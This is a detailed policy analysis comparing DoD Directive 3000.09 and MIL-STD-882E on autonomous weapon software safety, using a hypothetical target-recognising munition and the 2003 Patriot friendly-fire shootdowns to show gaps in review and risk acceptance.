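| Mode B, workable abort button | 2 | 1 | Required | High |
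| Mode A, classed as redundant fault tolerant | 3 | 2 | Not required | Serious |
| Mode A, classed as influential | 4 | 3 | Not required | Medium |

A program could try to reduce its work by arguing that the recogniser in mode A is merely influential. The recogniser puts marks on a screen, and the munition attacks nothing unless the operator picks a target. The operator can therefore avoid an accident by doing nothing, which fits the wording of category 4. This argument would change the index from 1 to 3 and remove the analysis of design and code, even though the network would make the same mistakes.

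The standard's glossary undermines the argument. Influential software produces "safety-related" information, and the glossary limits that term to accidents of marginal or negligible severity. Information that could lead an operator to kill bus passengers is safety-critical. On this reading, the recogniser belongs in category 3 at the lowest, and only if the munition has several independent protections against a wrong label, which one operator looking at one screen would hardly provide.

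However, the matrix gives an index of 3 for influential software with catastrophic consequences. Under a strict reading of the glossary, no software could have that combination. A program could therefore cite the matrix to defend the lower rating, and a safety reviewer could cite the glossary to reject it. The reviewer would have the better case if the operator saw only the images that the recogniser had flagged, because the recogniser would then largely determine what the operator could attack.

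The lower rating also applies only to suggesting targets. The software that steers the munition during its dive controls dangerous hardware, so it would need index 1 or 2 even in mode A, depending on the protections around it. If the same network also tracks the chosen vehicle during the dive, it would still need the work that tracking requires, even if its role on the operator's screen is rated influential. If the munition has both modes, the network would have to meet the requirements for mode B anyway.

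### Leaving out the tasks

A program can skip some or all of the tasks for an index, but it must then record the default risk level. Its manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper official can accept the risk, and must document that decision. Accepting a high or serious risk also requires the formal agreement of a representative of the weapon's users.

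This gives programs a reason to do the work, because a manager who skips code analysis for mode B has to ask someone to accept a high risk. But it also makes the choice of control category more important. If the program classes the recogniser as influential, it can skip the same analysis without recording a shortfall, because index 3 doesn't require it.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities acknowledge that budgets and schedules may lead programs to cut tasks, and warn that doing so will probably add to the risk or make it harder to satisfy the safety reviewers.

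### Reassessing the risk

Completing the tasks does not automatically make the risk low. Their results are evidence, which engineers use to decide how much the software contributes to the risk of each accident. An optional appendix to the standard offers criteria for rating a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident. They depend on how many independent safeguards, either interlocks or human actions, would still stand in the way:

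- **None:** high risk
- **One:** serious risk
- **Two:** medium risk
- **Three:** low risk

If testing showed that the recogniser sometimes labels buses as tanks, the defect would be a high risk in mode B without an abort button. In mode A, the operator's choice remains as one safeguard, so the risk would be serious, one level above the medium default for influential software. A second safeguard, such as a different person who could abort the dive, might lower the risk to medium, but only if that person would notice the mistake independently.

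The program must assess the risk again if accidents, user feedback or experience with similar weapons show that the earlier assessment was wrong. If the risk is higher than first assessed, an official must formally accept the new level.

### Turning the index into daily work

For example, the standard requires a program to analyse its architecture but doesn't specify how or what documents to produce. According to a briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, the missing details were scattered through a separate joint handbook on software safety. Customers and contractors also struggled to turn the standard's objectives into requirements a contractor could carry out.

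The 2018 guide is meant to solve this problem. It breaks software safety into 13 main tasks, which run from planning before the contract to managing changes after delivery. An appendix lists detailed activities and marks whether each one is required at every index or only at some. It also names the people responsible and the documents that should result, so a contractor can show evidence that it did the work.

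For index 1, the guide breaks "analysis of code" into questions. Reviewers check whether the code does what its designers intended, whether its timing and sequence are right, and whether it can handle abnormal inputs. They also look for unused code and unintended functions, and consider whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision. These questions are much harder to apply to the learned numbers in a recogniser than to rules a programmer wrote. The Navy had Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute review an earlier version of the guide, and the section on code analysis changed as a result.

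The guide is also more specific about testing. Tests should show that the software performs its function at the right time and in the right order, in normal and abnormal conditions, and does nothing its designers did not intend. They should also show that it can detect its own faults, keep them from spreading, and alert the people or systems that have to respond. For the example munition, this would include testing the recogniser when dust covers the camera as well as when the picture is clear.

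Programs may adapt the list of tasks if both the customer and the contractor approve. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities prefer that programs change which tasks apply at each index rather than reword the tasks. Rewording is a last resort for special circumstances. For instance, a program with an extraordinary number of safety-related requirements and a tight budget and schedule might reword a review task to cover only the safety-critical requirements, and would have to document its reasons.

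The guide covers software updates more clearly than the directive, which requires a new senior review only for substantial changes. Under the guide, safety engineers must review every proposed change to the weapon's software. The program must then analyse and test the modified function at the level of rigor assigned to that function, and check that whatever worked before still does. If a program retrained the recogniser on more pictures of tanks, it might not need another senior review, but it would have to repeat much of its safety work.

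According to the guide, a program will probably fall short of the services' safety requirements if the contract's statement of work does not specify these tasks. Separately, a Pentagon instruction cited in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) requires the government's lead systems engineer on a program to apply the methods of MIL-STD-882E and use the joint handbook as a guide to acceptable software risk.

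### Civilian harm in Change 1

Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard in September 2023, three days before the deadline in the Pentagon's plan for reducing such harm. It defines civilian harm as the death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives, caused by military operations during hostilities. Programs should also consider, to the extent practicable, other harm to the people, services and infrastructure on which civilian life depends.

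Besides a way to abort an attack after launch, the plan mentioned ways to make a weapon safe and to adjust the size of an explosion, according to Hales. The example munition could have a fuze that disarms itself if the munition finds no target and a warhead with a setting for a smaller explosion near buildings. But Change 1 does not require any of these features in a particular weapon.

Hales's summary of the amendment lists no changes to the severity categories, the control categories or the matrix. The death of a civilian was already catastrophic under the 2012 text, so Change 1 does not raise the recogniser's index in mode B. The old categories fit some other civilian harms badly. Suppose the munition destroys an unoccupied truck carrying a town's water purification equipment, worth $300,000. Judged by cost, the accident is only marginal, even if thousands of people lose clean water. Engineers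 could rate it higher only by tracing later illnesses or deaths to the attack.

### The planned revision

The Pentagon has also considered replacing MIL-STD-882E. Federal agencies must use standards from outside the government where lawful and practical, so a joint working group looked at 31 candidates in 2022. Only one, from the engineering association SAE International, seemed viable. Hales reports that the group rejected it that December, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to known risks.

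The department's standardization council then told the group to consult outside standards bodies again and look for gaps in MIL-STD-882E, which produced the list of 62. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the technical experts had ranked the gaps by priority and suggested remedies, and that the voting members had six meetings scheduled between August and October 2024 to discuss them. Any revision would come out in stages, first MIL-STD-882F and then MIL-STD-882G, so MIL-STD-882F might close only some of the gaps.

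The public summary does not list the 62 gaps, but some probably concern machine learning. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) listed AI and civilian harm as topics for MIL-STD-882F. Mutuel works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which had begun to rewrite its own software safety regulation for AI without waiting for the new standard. The office planned to adapt the criteria for severity, software control and level of rigor, and how it assesses defects and changes.

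The office expected to certify only AI systems whose decisions people could override. It was also trying system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for hazards that arise even when no component fails. Engineers map who or what controls each part of a system, then consider what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, badly timed, too long or too short. When the office applied the method to the Army's future helicopters and the drones they would launch, it found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. Mutuel considered the approach promising but not a complete solution.

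MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 still appears to be current. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. Since the Air Force is responsible for preparing the next edition, it would probably have cited MIL-STD-882F if that had been available.

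## Why do the two documents disagree about which weapons need most scrutiny?

A weapon can need the most demanding software safety work under MIL-STD-882E and still be exempt from senior review under the directive, and a weapon that requires senior review can need less demanding software safety work. This is mainly because the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, while the standard sorts software by how much harm an accident could do and whether anything could stop it in time.

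### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself. MIL-STD-882E calls software autonomous if it controls hazardous hardware and nothing can safely interrupt it, even if it has nothing to do with targets. A program that runs the fuel pump in a missile's engine could be autonomous under the standard.

"Semi-autonomous" also has two meanings. A semi-autonomous weapon leaves the choice of target to an operator, whereas semi-autonomous software usually leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. The example munition in mode B, where it chooses its own targets, would be an autonomous weapon with semi-autonomous software if it had a workable abort button. A fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself after launch, is a semi-autonomous weapon with autonomous software.

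The documents also differ on who can exercise control. DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an operator as a person, so a separate program that could cancel an attack would not make mode B an operator-supervised weapon. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, that program might lower the recogniser's control category.

Finally, the directive classifies a weapon as a whole, but the standard rates each software function separately, so functions in the same munition can have different indexes.

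### Six systems compared

The table classifies six systems under both documents, based on each system's most important software function. It assumes that an accident with any system except the jammer could kill someone. For the jammer, the severity depends on what it interferes with. A real program would have to justify its own ratings.

| System | Class under the directive | Senior review | Software function | Control category | Criticality index |
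|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence battery that fires unless an operator stops it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Exempt | Identifying and engaging threats | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Homing after launch | 1 | 1 |
| Example munition with only mode A | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Suggesting targets to the operator | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Example munition in mode B | Autonomous | Required | Choosing targets | 1 | 1 |
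| Non-lethal jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | Exempt | Choosing what to jam | 1 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| Flight-control software on an unarmed aircraft | Not covered | Not required | Steering the aircraft | 1 | 1 |

Only mode B needs senior approval, although four of the six systems have index 1 and the jammer might.

Directive 3000.09 exempts the missile defence battery from senior review because it defends people against attacks that leave little time to react. A wrong shot is just as deadly whatever the battery's purpose, so under MIL-STD-882E its software still gets criticality index 1, which requires the most rigorous safety work.

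DoD Directive 3000.09 counts a crew's choice of target before firing a fire-and-forget missile as enough human selection, even if the missile finds that target only after launch. The crew must rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If another ship sails into view, the missile may hit that ship instead, and nobody can call it back. The missile's homing software therefore falls into control category 1 under MIL-STD-882E.

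For the example munition, the two documents at least agree on the order of scrutiny. In mode A, the operator chooses each target, which removes the need for senior review. The same choice lowers the recogniser's index by only one or two levels, and perhaps not at all if nothing else guards against a wrong label.

The jammer is exempt from senior review because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, but a non-lethal weapon can still cause a fatal accident. If the jammer could disrupt the navigation of a passenger aircraft, its software would need the level of rigor set by index 1. If it could only interrupt a weather radar for a few minutes, index 4 might be enough.

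The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, although a large surveillance drone could still crash into a village.

The documents also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a device at a base's perimeter, rather than an operator, chose which approaching people to blast with painfully loud sound. It would need both senior approvals because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only force used against equipment. If the worst credible accident were temporary hearing damage and a few lost work days, its software criticality index would be 3.

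### Sorting weapons by function

A test based on what a weapon does is easy to apply early. Program staff know whether a proposed weapon will select its own targets long before engineers have a detailed design to analyse. The senior officials have to make their first decision before formal development, when any estimate of the hazards would be rough.

A program would also find it harder to argue a weapon into a lower class under the directive. Under MIL-STD-882E, it can claim that operators will catch most of a recogniser's mistakes, or that a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. Under the directive, it would have to claim that mode B doesn't select targets, which isn't plausible.

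Function also matters because of an objection that has little to do with accidents. Suppose mode B worked perfectly and attacked only enemy tanks. Safety engineers would have little left to fix, but many people would still object to letting software choose whom to kill, and the government that fielded the weapon would have to answer them. A hazard analysis doesn't cover this objection, because killing enemy tank crews is the munition's purpose, so the objection belongs in a review of how people exercise judgment over the weapon.

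This test's weakness is its sharp boundary. An operator who takes two seconds to click on whatever the recogniser has marked keeps the munition in mode A, and so out of senior review. The directive's general policy requires weapons to allow appropriate judgment, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't distinguish a considered choice from a reflexive click. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

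The directive's test also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which can be hard for outsiders to establish. Just Security describes a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible autonomous use in Libya, where it reportedly attacked without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator fully controls the drone's precision strikes.

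If only a software setting or a standing order keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, a unit whose radio links are being jammed has a strong reason to change that setting or order. The directive forbids such a change without approval, but commanders would have to enforce that rule during a war.

A test based on function and intended use can exempt weapons from senior review even though they could kill the wrong people. The missile defence battery is the clearest example.

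### Sorting weapons by hazard

A test based on hazard would apply wherever software could do serious harm, including in the missile defence battery and the unarmed aircraft. It would treat mode B the same whether the munition was used to attack tanks or to defend a convoy of uncrewed trucks, even though the second use could be exempt from senior review. A promise to use the weapon carefully would count for little unless engineers could point to a real safeguard.

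Severity is a poor way to sort weapons because almost every weapon with an explosive warhead could kill someone by accident, which puts it in the catastrophic category. The distinctions between weapons therefore depend mostly on the control category. Sorting by control category still leaves large groups together, since mode B has index 1 with or without a good abort button.

If index 1 triggered senior review, the three officials would have to consider fuzes, autopilots and homing missiles as well as mode B, and could hardly give them all serious attention. Whether a weapon was reviewed would also depend on the program's own choice of control category, so a program that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to choose a lower one. That choice can leave a lot of room for argument, as with the recogniser in mode A, for which a program could claim a lower rating.

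### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot's job in the invasion was to defend against ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

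At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no response. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

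The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about.

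The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the aircraft around them. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

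US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so Patriot could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at a battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The director did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

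The interceptor's seeker looked for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be in its view. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identified the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala on 2 April. The accident shows that an interceptor that searches for its own target after launch can hit something other than its intended target.

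Investigators disagreed about how much to blame individuals. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that a military investigation had traced the F/A-18's loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

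The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls in the wider system. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information with each other. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

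The Army had known about some of the technical problems. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported that operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully solve this, and the training did not prepare operators for it. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

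Patriot's record looks worse when friendly fire is counted per engagement than per coalition sortie. US units fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two, which is 18% of engagements but about one in 20,000 sorties. By the example probabilities in MIL-STD-882E, the rate per engagement is "frequent" and the risk is "high", while the rate per sortie is "remote" and the risk is "serious". Both calculations are correct, but a more senior official would have to accept the risk under the first.

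### How each approach would treat Patriot

Neither the directive nor MIL-STD-882E existed in 2003. Under the current directive, Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt from senior review because an operator could stop it, its intended targets were missiles, and it defended bases and troops against attacks that left very little time to react. In that case, senior officials would not have had to examine its broad criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

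Patriot would still have to meet the directive's general interface requirements, and a clear status display might have reminded the tactical director that the batteries were in automatic mode. But because Patriot would be exempt from senior review, no senior official would have to verify that its interface met those requirements.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the software that classified and engaged threats in automatic mode would have index 1. The Tornado's case is less clear because the crew decided to fire. A program could argue that the software only supplied information for a critical decision, with independent protections against a mistake, and so belonged in category 3 with index 2. The accident suggests that this argument would have been optimistic, because the aircraft's identification equipment failed while the battery lacked both a set of codes and a good communications link.

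With either index, analysts reviewing the software's requirements should have asked why the criteria covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have. On this evidence, the standard would have directed attention to the right place, whereas the directive would not. Even so, more analysis might not have saved the three aircrew, because earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem and the Army did not fully deal with it.

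There is a good argument for letting Patriot fire automatically. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war.

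But this argument for having an automatic mode doesn't justify exempting it from senior review. The review would take place before the weapon is fielded, so it wouldn't slow down a crew in combat. The officials could also review a weapon that is now exempt less thoroughly than mode B, for instance by checking only the safety results for its targeting software.

### Unintended engagements and mishaps

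The directive and the standard also use different terms for what can go wrong. The directive uses "unintended engagement" for an attack on a target that nobody meant to attack, while the standard uses "mishap" for an event that causes harm nobody intended. An event can therefore be either, both or neither.

The last column below uses the definition of civilian harm from Change 1.

| Event | Unintended engagement | Mishap | Civilian harm |
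|---|---|---|---|
| The munition's battery catches fire in storage and burns a loader | No | Yes | No |
| Mode B attacks a bus but misses, and nobody is hurt | Yes | No | No |
| Mode B destroys a bus and kills its passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot shoots down a friendly military aircraft | Yes | Yes, on a plain reading | No |
| A lawful attack kills civilians whose deaths the commander foresaw and accepted | No | Probably not | Yes |

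The hardest case is a weapon that works exactly as designed but attacks the wrong object. The Tornado shootdown is close to that, because the aircraft's flight path met the criteria in Patriot's computer and the Patriot crew followed the rules.

Under the directive, this is still an unintended engagement, because the operators did not intend to hit a Tornado. They did intend to hit the object on their display, but the definition would be almost useless if mislabeling the target made an attack intended. It is also a failure, which the directive defines to include a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". Patriot may have performed as designed, but nobody intended it to identify a British aircraft as a missile.

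The incident also appears to fit the standard's definition of a mishap, though this is more open to argument. The definition requires only that the death be unintentional, and the crew did not mean to kill two British airmen. Someone could still argue that system safety covers only weapons that explode or fire by accident, and that choosing the right target is a matter for tactics and rules of engagement, because the crew launched the missile deliberately and the standard's foreword refers to protecting people from "accidental" death.

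If attacking the wrong object does not count as a mishap, a recognition error in mode B creates no hazard to rate. Developers could then skip the work that index 1 requires for the recogniser, even though the recogniser is the part of the munition most likely to kill the wrong people.

Pentagon practice supports the broader reading. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), written for use with the safety standard, lists "Engagement/Firing upon unintended targets" among nine top-level mishaps. It lists inadvertent firing of a weapon separately, so the phrase does not refer to accidental launches. The guide also warns that a weapon without direct human control could strike a target that is no longer hostile, where a person might have noticed the change.

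The guide is only advice and is older than MIL-STD-882E. It mainly covers systems designed to return or be recovered, and it excludes missiles, so it probably does not apply to the example munition. It is still good evidence of how the department's safety specialists understood the word.

Everyday usage of "mishap" is similar. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two F/A-18s and fired at them, hitting one. The military news site Task & Purpose called this a mishap, along with the loss of a jet that fell off an aircraft carrier. The captain had decided to fire, a decision investigators found "neither reasonable nor prudent", so a mishap can evidently include a deliberate shot.

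Change 1 settles only part of the question. It makes clear that programs should consider civilian deaths in attacks, so if mode B destroys a bus, it would be hard to argue that the standard excludes those deaths. But the definition does not include friendly troops, so it would not have covered the aircrew in 2003.

The new wording of the foreword, as quoted by Hales, lists protecting personnel from accidental death and reducing the risk of civilian harm as separate goals. They are probably separate because civilian harm includes deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted, which are not accidents. But someone who prefers the narrow reading could even cite the separation as evidence that harm from attacks is not accidental. The doubt would be removed if the definition of a mishap explicitly included attacks on unintended targets, but Hales lists no change to that definition.

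### The 2026 debate over definitions

President Trump's order to update the directive prompted proposals to change its definitions. The broadest is in *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be inside a munition or be software that commands munitions from elsewhere.

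Bondar and Mande argue that the choice of target is moving from individual weapons to the software that coordinates them. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones, and its Delta software combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors so that units can coordinate the drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to choose targets and assign weapons to them by itself. If the directive's reviewers looked only at the drones, they could approve every drone in a network without examining the software that chose their targets.

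The existing definition may already cover part of this because it applies to weapon systems, not just munitions. A network that chose a target and sent a drone to attack it without an operator would arguably qualify. An explicit rule would still help because, without one, the services could treat the software and the drone as separate products and submit neither for review.

The proposal's scope is a bigger problem. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their definition. This wording could include a program that only recommends targets to a human planner, or one that sorts intelligence reports. If all such software needed senior approval, the officials would be as overloaded as if they reviewed everything with index 1.

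The proposal also leaves open how approval would work for software that changes frequently. The directive's two reviews suit a munition with a clear fielding date, but a targeting program might receive updates every week, and someone would have to decide which ones needed new approval. This could hinder Bondar and Mande's other aim of getting the US military to adopt autonomous systems faster.

Just Security opposes a "wholesale overhaul" of the present terms and prefers to clarify them. It wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. It notes that different groups already use competing terms for autonomy, and a completely new definition could add to the confusion. Congress, companies and other governments need a shared vocabulary for oversight or negotiation.

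The meaning of "autonomous" can vary even within a single proposal. CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, but also states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can plan its route, navigate without GPS, find a target and choose how to strike it. Under the directive, a weapon needs only to select and engage targets to count as autonomous.

Still, both sides agree about much of the problem. Just Security also predicts that autonomy will spread across networks of weapons and software, and calls for the directive to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to redefine "autonomous weapon system" or explain how the current definition applies to such networks.

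When a contract requires MIL-STD-882E, the standard already covers software that supplies safety-critical information, wherever that software runs. The CSIS definition would therefore bring the directive's coverage closer to the standard's. But neither proposal would by itself send a system like Patriot to senior review. Patriot already meets the definition of an autonomous weapon and is exempt because of how the military uses it.

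## Who accepts the risk that remains?

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, an official has to accept the remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it. The senior reviewers under the directive check a whole weapon against a list of criteria and approve or reject it, but they do not accept a stated level of risk. Nothing in the directive, MIL-STD-882E or the Pentagon's engineering instruction requires anyone to send these reviewers the record of accepted risks.

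### The official for each level of risk

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also called Instruction 5000.88.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user's representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
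| Medium or low | Program manager | No |

A component acquisition executive is the chief weapons buyer of a military service or defense agency, and a program executive officer runs a group of related programs. The defense acquisition executive is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before fielding. The instruction does not specify when the Under Secretary accepts a high risk in place of a service's own acquisition executive.

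The lead systems engineer must document the risk acceptance before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. The rule protects test crews as well as combat units, so the example munition would need some of these signatures long before anyone proposed fielding it.

The user's representative speaks for the units that will operate the weapon. According to a briefing published by NDIA, this person should hold a rank comparable to the official accepting the risk, and on a joint program each participating service must agree. This agreement has to come before the acceptance, so the representative can apparently block an acceptance. The briefing describes the agreement as a recommendation, so the official can still refuse the risk after the representative agrees.

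The record must describe the risk in the standard's terms for severity, probability and software, unless the service has formally approved substitutes. Programs on the Pentagon's main route for major weapons must also keep a summary of each identified risk and its status. The U.S. Air Force (2023) told its main acquisition centre to keep a database of accepted high and serious risks, open to Air Force safety offices "and others, as required".

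Local rules can move these decisions down the hierarchy. A supplement that the Department of the Air Force issued in May 2026 lets the commander of Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the centre. The centre must notify two higher safety offices within five working days of the decision. These rules cover the centre's own facilities and work, not the programs that develop weapons.

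### New titles since 2025

Instruction 5000.88 was still in force without amendment in September 2026, according to the Department of War's index, *DoW Issuances*. The instruction's predecessor had the same levels, according to a briefing from NDIA (2015), but some of the officials now have new titles and more power.

On 7 November 2025, Secretary Hegseth issued three memoranda on buying and selling weapons, according to the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes a new official, the portfolio acquisition executive, who can move money between related programs and change a weapon's features to deliver it on time. The strategy also calls for a "mandate to accept more risk". That passage is about the whole acquisition system and does not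 mention safety.

The Air Force renamed all its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives", effective 4 July 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process guide until the underlying policies change. The Navy created three more portfolio acquisition executive posts in May, including one for munitions, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026). A portfolio acquisition executive is therefore probably the right person to accept a serious risk, although Instruction 5000.88 uses the old title.

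The Air Force also delegated milestone decisions to these executives, with some exceptions. The same executive can now accept a serious risk that a weapon will attack the wrong vehicle and then decide that the weapon is ready for the next stage. The U.S. Navy expects its executives to balance cost, schedule and performance "with a clear priority on time to field". An executive under that pressure has a reason to prefer that a risk be rated serious rather than high, because someone more senior has to accept a high risk.

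### Approval and acceptance

The directive requires designers to minimize failures, and defines minimizing them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition does not specify an acceptable level. The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the approval criteria do not refer to these thresholds.

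The text allows two readings of who decides what risk is acceptable for a particular weapon, and neither is satisfactory. The three approvers might decide, since they have to verify that the design minimizes failures, but the criteria do not require anyone to show them a probability. Or they might rely on the acquisition executive who accepted the risk under MIL-STD-882E, in which case someone outside the senior review has settled one of its main questions.

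Risk acceptance also lapses more easily than senior approval. NDIA's briefing describes an acceptance as valid only for a particular weapon configuration and set of operating conditions. A senior approval lasts until the weapon changes substantially. Retraining the munition's recogniser might therefore require a new risk acceptance but no new senior approval.

There is some reason to keep the two decisions separate. Three senior Pentagon officials have little to add about a hazard such as an overheating battery, and a service's acquisition executive is not the obvious person to decide whether software should choose whom to kill. However, both decisions depend on how often the target recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank.

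### The signatures for mode B

Suppose the Army buys the munition with mode B, in which the munition chooses its own targets, and obtains no waiver. The table lists the decisions the Army needs and the information the rules guarantee each official.

| Stage | Who signs | What they decide | What they must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tests that expose people to hazards | Program manager, portfolio executive or Army acquisition executive, depending on the risk | To accept the risk of each hazard | The assessment of that hazard |
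| Before each serious or high acceptance | User's representative | To agree to the acceptance | A part in the safety process throughout |
| Before formal development | Army lawyers | Whether the weapon appears lawful | The proposed design and use |
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and research, and the Vice Chairman | To approve development | Evidence on the design, plans and preliminary legal review |
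| Start of formal development | Milestone decision authority | To commit to development | The status of serious and high risks |
| Before fielding | The same risk officials and user's representative | To accept the risks of operational use | Updated assessments |
| Before fielding | Weapon safety board and Army lawyers | Whether the weapon is safe and lawful enough to proceed | The safety evidence and the final design |
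| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the Vice Chairman | To approve fielding | Evidence on testing, training, safety features and law |
| Before operators use it | The Army | To certify that operators have had the right training | Training results |
| Fielding | The official responsible for the fielding decision | To release the weapon to units | The status of serious and high risks |

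If the Army dropped mode B, the munition would no longer need the two sets of senior approvals. The Army's acquisition executive could then be the most senior person to accept a risk to bystanders.

With mode B, the senior reviewers could miss a high software risk. The program manager might skip the code analysis, perhaps because reading the recogniser's learned numbers would reveal little. MIL-STD-882E would then set the risk at high by default. The Army's acquisition executive would accept it, with the agreement of the user's representative, and the lead systems engineer would file the record. The papers for the senior review would accurately describe the safety features and test results but omit the risk level, because no criterion requires it. Three officials would approve the weapon without learning that a colleague had accepted a risk at the standard's highest level.

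The approvers could still find out by asking, or from the acquisition and testing staff in their working group. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment would already know if they had personally accepted the risk as defense acquisition executive. Instruction 5000.88 requires fielding decisions to "address the status of all serious and high" risks. Directive 3000.09 treats the senior approval as a separate step before fielding, though a strict official might count it as a fielding decision. Even then, an official could address the status of a risk without seeing the assessment behind it.

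An abort button might not lower the risk enough to change who must accept it. The Arnold test centre assumes that people get between one in 1,000 and one in 10 safety-critical actions wrong. It therefore does not let a program that relies on human action as a main safeguard claim an accident probability below level C, "occasional" in MIL-STD-882E. If the Army applied that rule to mode B, an accident that killed bus passengers would remain a high risk.

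If "mishap" is read narrowly, so that it excludes attacks on the wrong target, nobody would have to accept the risk of the recogniser's mistakes. The senior review would then be the only one of the two processes where those mistakes came up.

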